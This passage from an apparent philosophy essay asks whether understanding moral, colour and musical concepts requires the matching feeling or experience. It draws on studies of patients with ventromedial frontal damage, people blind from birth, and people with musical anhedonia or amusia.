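Roskies (2006) answers in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that reasoning from assumptions can't explain what the patients say. Suppose a patient accepts only that *if* enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them. That doesn't tell him how to answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" To say yes, as other people do, he also needs to hold that enslaving people *is* wrong. Cholbi could say that the patient merely supposes this, but then Cholbi has to explain why a brain injury would turn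 a lifelong belief into a supposition with the same content.

Cholbi also argues that patients who misread other people's minds can't reliably report their own beliefs. Roskies replies that people can know they believe something without being able to say who else does. Fermat, for example, knew he believed his last theorem but would have had no grounds for attributing that belief to anyone else.

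Roskies has the stronger argument. Cholbi's remaining evidence is that the patients don't act on their judgments, but the dispute is about whether a person can believe something moral without acting on it. The outcome matters little to the question of understanding, because Cholbi grants that the patients' moral concepts are intact. Both philosophers rely on a small number of patients, and others have denied that these patients lack moral motivation. The patients' feelings are also weakened rather than absent.

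### Color without sight

Studies of blindness avoid one of these difficulties, because a person blind from birth has clearly never seen red. John Locke thought such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but would never understand color. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University tested this claim in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021).

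The blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in color than two cars, and they gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign has to be recognizable while a car's color is a matter of taste. Barratt, a science writer, adds that blind participants made the same kinds of inference about objects they had never heard of.

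According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, blind people also know how colors are related, for example that red is closer to orange than to green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age even share sighted people's odd tendency to judge red heavier than yellow, though the tendency is weaker.

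Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps. In an earlier study by Bedny's group, which Inverse describes, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and color. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups knew elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. It also cites research in which most of the blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color to group them.

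These small studies tested what people know about color, not whether they can apply color words to objects in front of them. Smith's imaginary blind woman can apply color words only because she has a machine. The real participants are more like someone who knows what villagers use "chaste" for and how they argue about it, but is less sure which arrangements the villagers call chaste. The findings make it harder to insist that understanding a concept always requires the experience associated with it, though a defender of that view can reply that these participants still don't know what red looks like.

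### Music without pleasure

People with specific musical anhedonia get little or no pleasure from music, though they still enjoy things such as food and sex. If they could tell a mournful piece from a triumphant one as well as anyone else, that would show that recognizing what music expresses doesn't depend on enjoying it. However, their condition may not be a complete lack of musical pleasure. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia* reports that they still have one form of it.

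The closest evidence about recognizing emotion comes from people with congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty with pitch. In *Influence of Background Musical Emotions on Attention in Congenital Amusia*, participants with amusia sorted pieces by the emotion expressed about as accurately as other people, although they rated the emotions as less intense. They were also still sensitive to pleasant music, so they didn't lack the feeling. Other studies have found that people with amusia are worse at recognizing emotion in music. Many people with amusia say that music involves them little emotionally, but some respond much as other listeners do, according to *Preserved appreciation of aesthetic elements of speech and music prosody*.

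Sorting music by emotion is also easier than the judgments Sibley had in mind, because tempo and loudness might be enough to separate a sad tune from a happy one. A harder test would be to have people with musical anhedonia judge whether a slow movement is moving or merely sentimental, using pieces they had never heard anyone discuss.

### Growing up among people who use the words

All these people grew up among speakers who used the words they learned. In Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021), Bedny suggests that blind people learn about color casually, through conversation and reading. Blair's men had heard parents, teachers and judges call acts wrong, and Saver and Damasio's patient had learned moral words decades before his operation. Like programs trained on ordinary text, they had access to other people's evaluations. Their competence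 bears on whether understanding needs feeling, but it can't show that neutral facts alone would have taught them where the words apply.

Feeling might also matter more for learning a value word than for keeping it. Roskies thinks people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to retain them, just as patients with hippocampal damage can't form new memories of events but keep many old ones. Blair (2017) also argues in *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality* that important parts of moral development depend on emotional learning.

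Roskies's evidence is a 1999 study by Steven Anderson and colleagues of two adults who suffered the damage before they were sixteen months old. Unlike patients injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Roskies concludes that early damage prevents people from learning moral concepts. Two people are too few to support that conclusion, and they might have understood "wrong" but cared only about being caught. Their injuries may also have made it harder for them to learn from the consequences of any of their actions, not just in moral matters.

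If Roskies is right, even years of hearing people call acts cruel or unfair may not be enough to teach moral concepts to someone whose injury prevents emotional responses. An outsider with the same injury and only neutral facts to learn from would presumably do worse. But the observer in the village has no such injury and learned "cruel" and "unfair" as a child, so her difficulty with "chaste" is much narrower than the injured learners' difficulty with "wrong".
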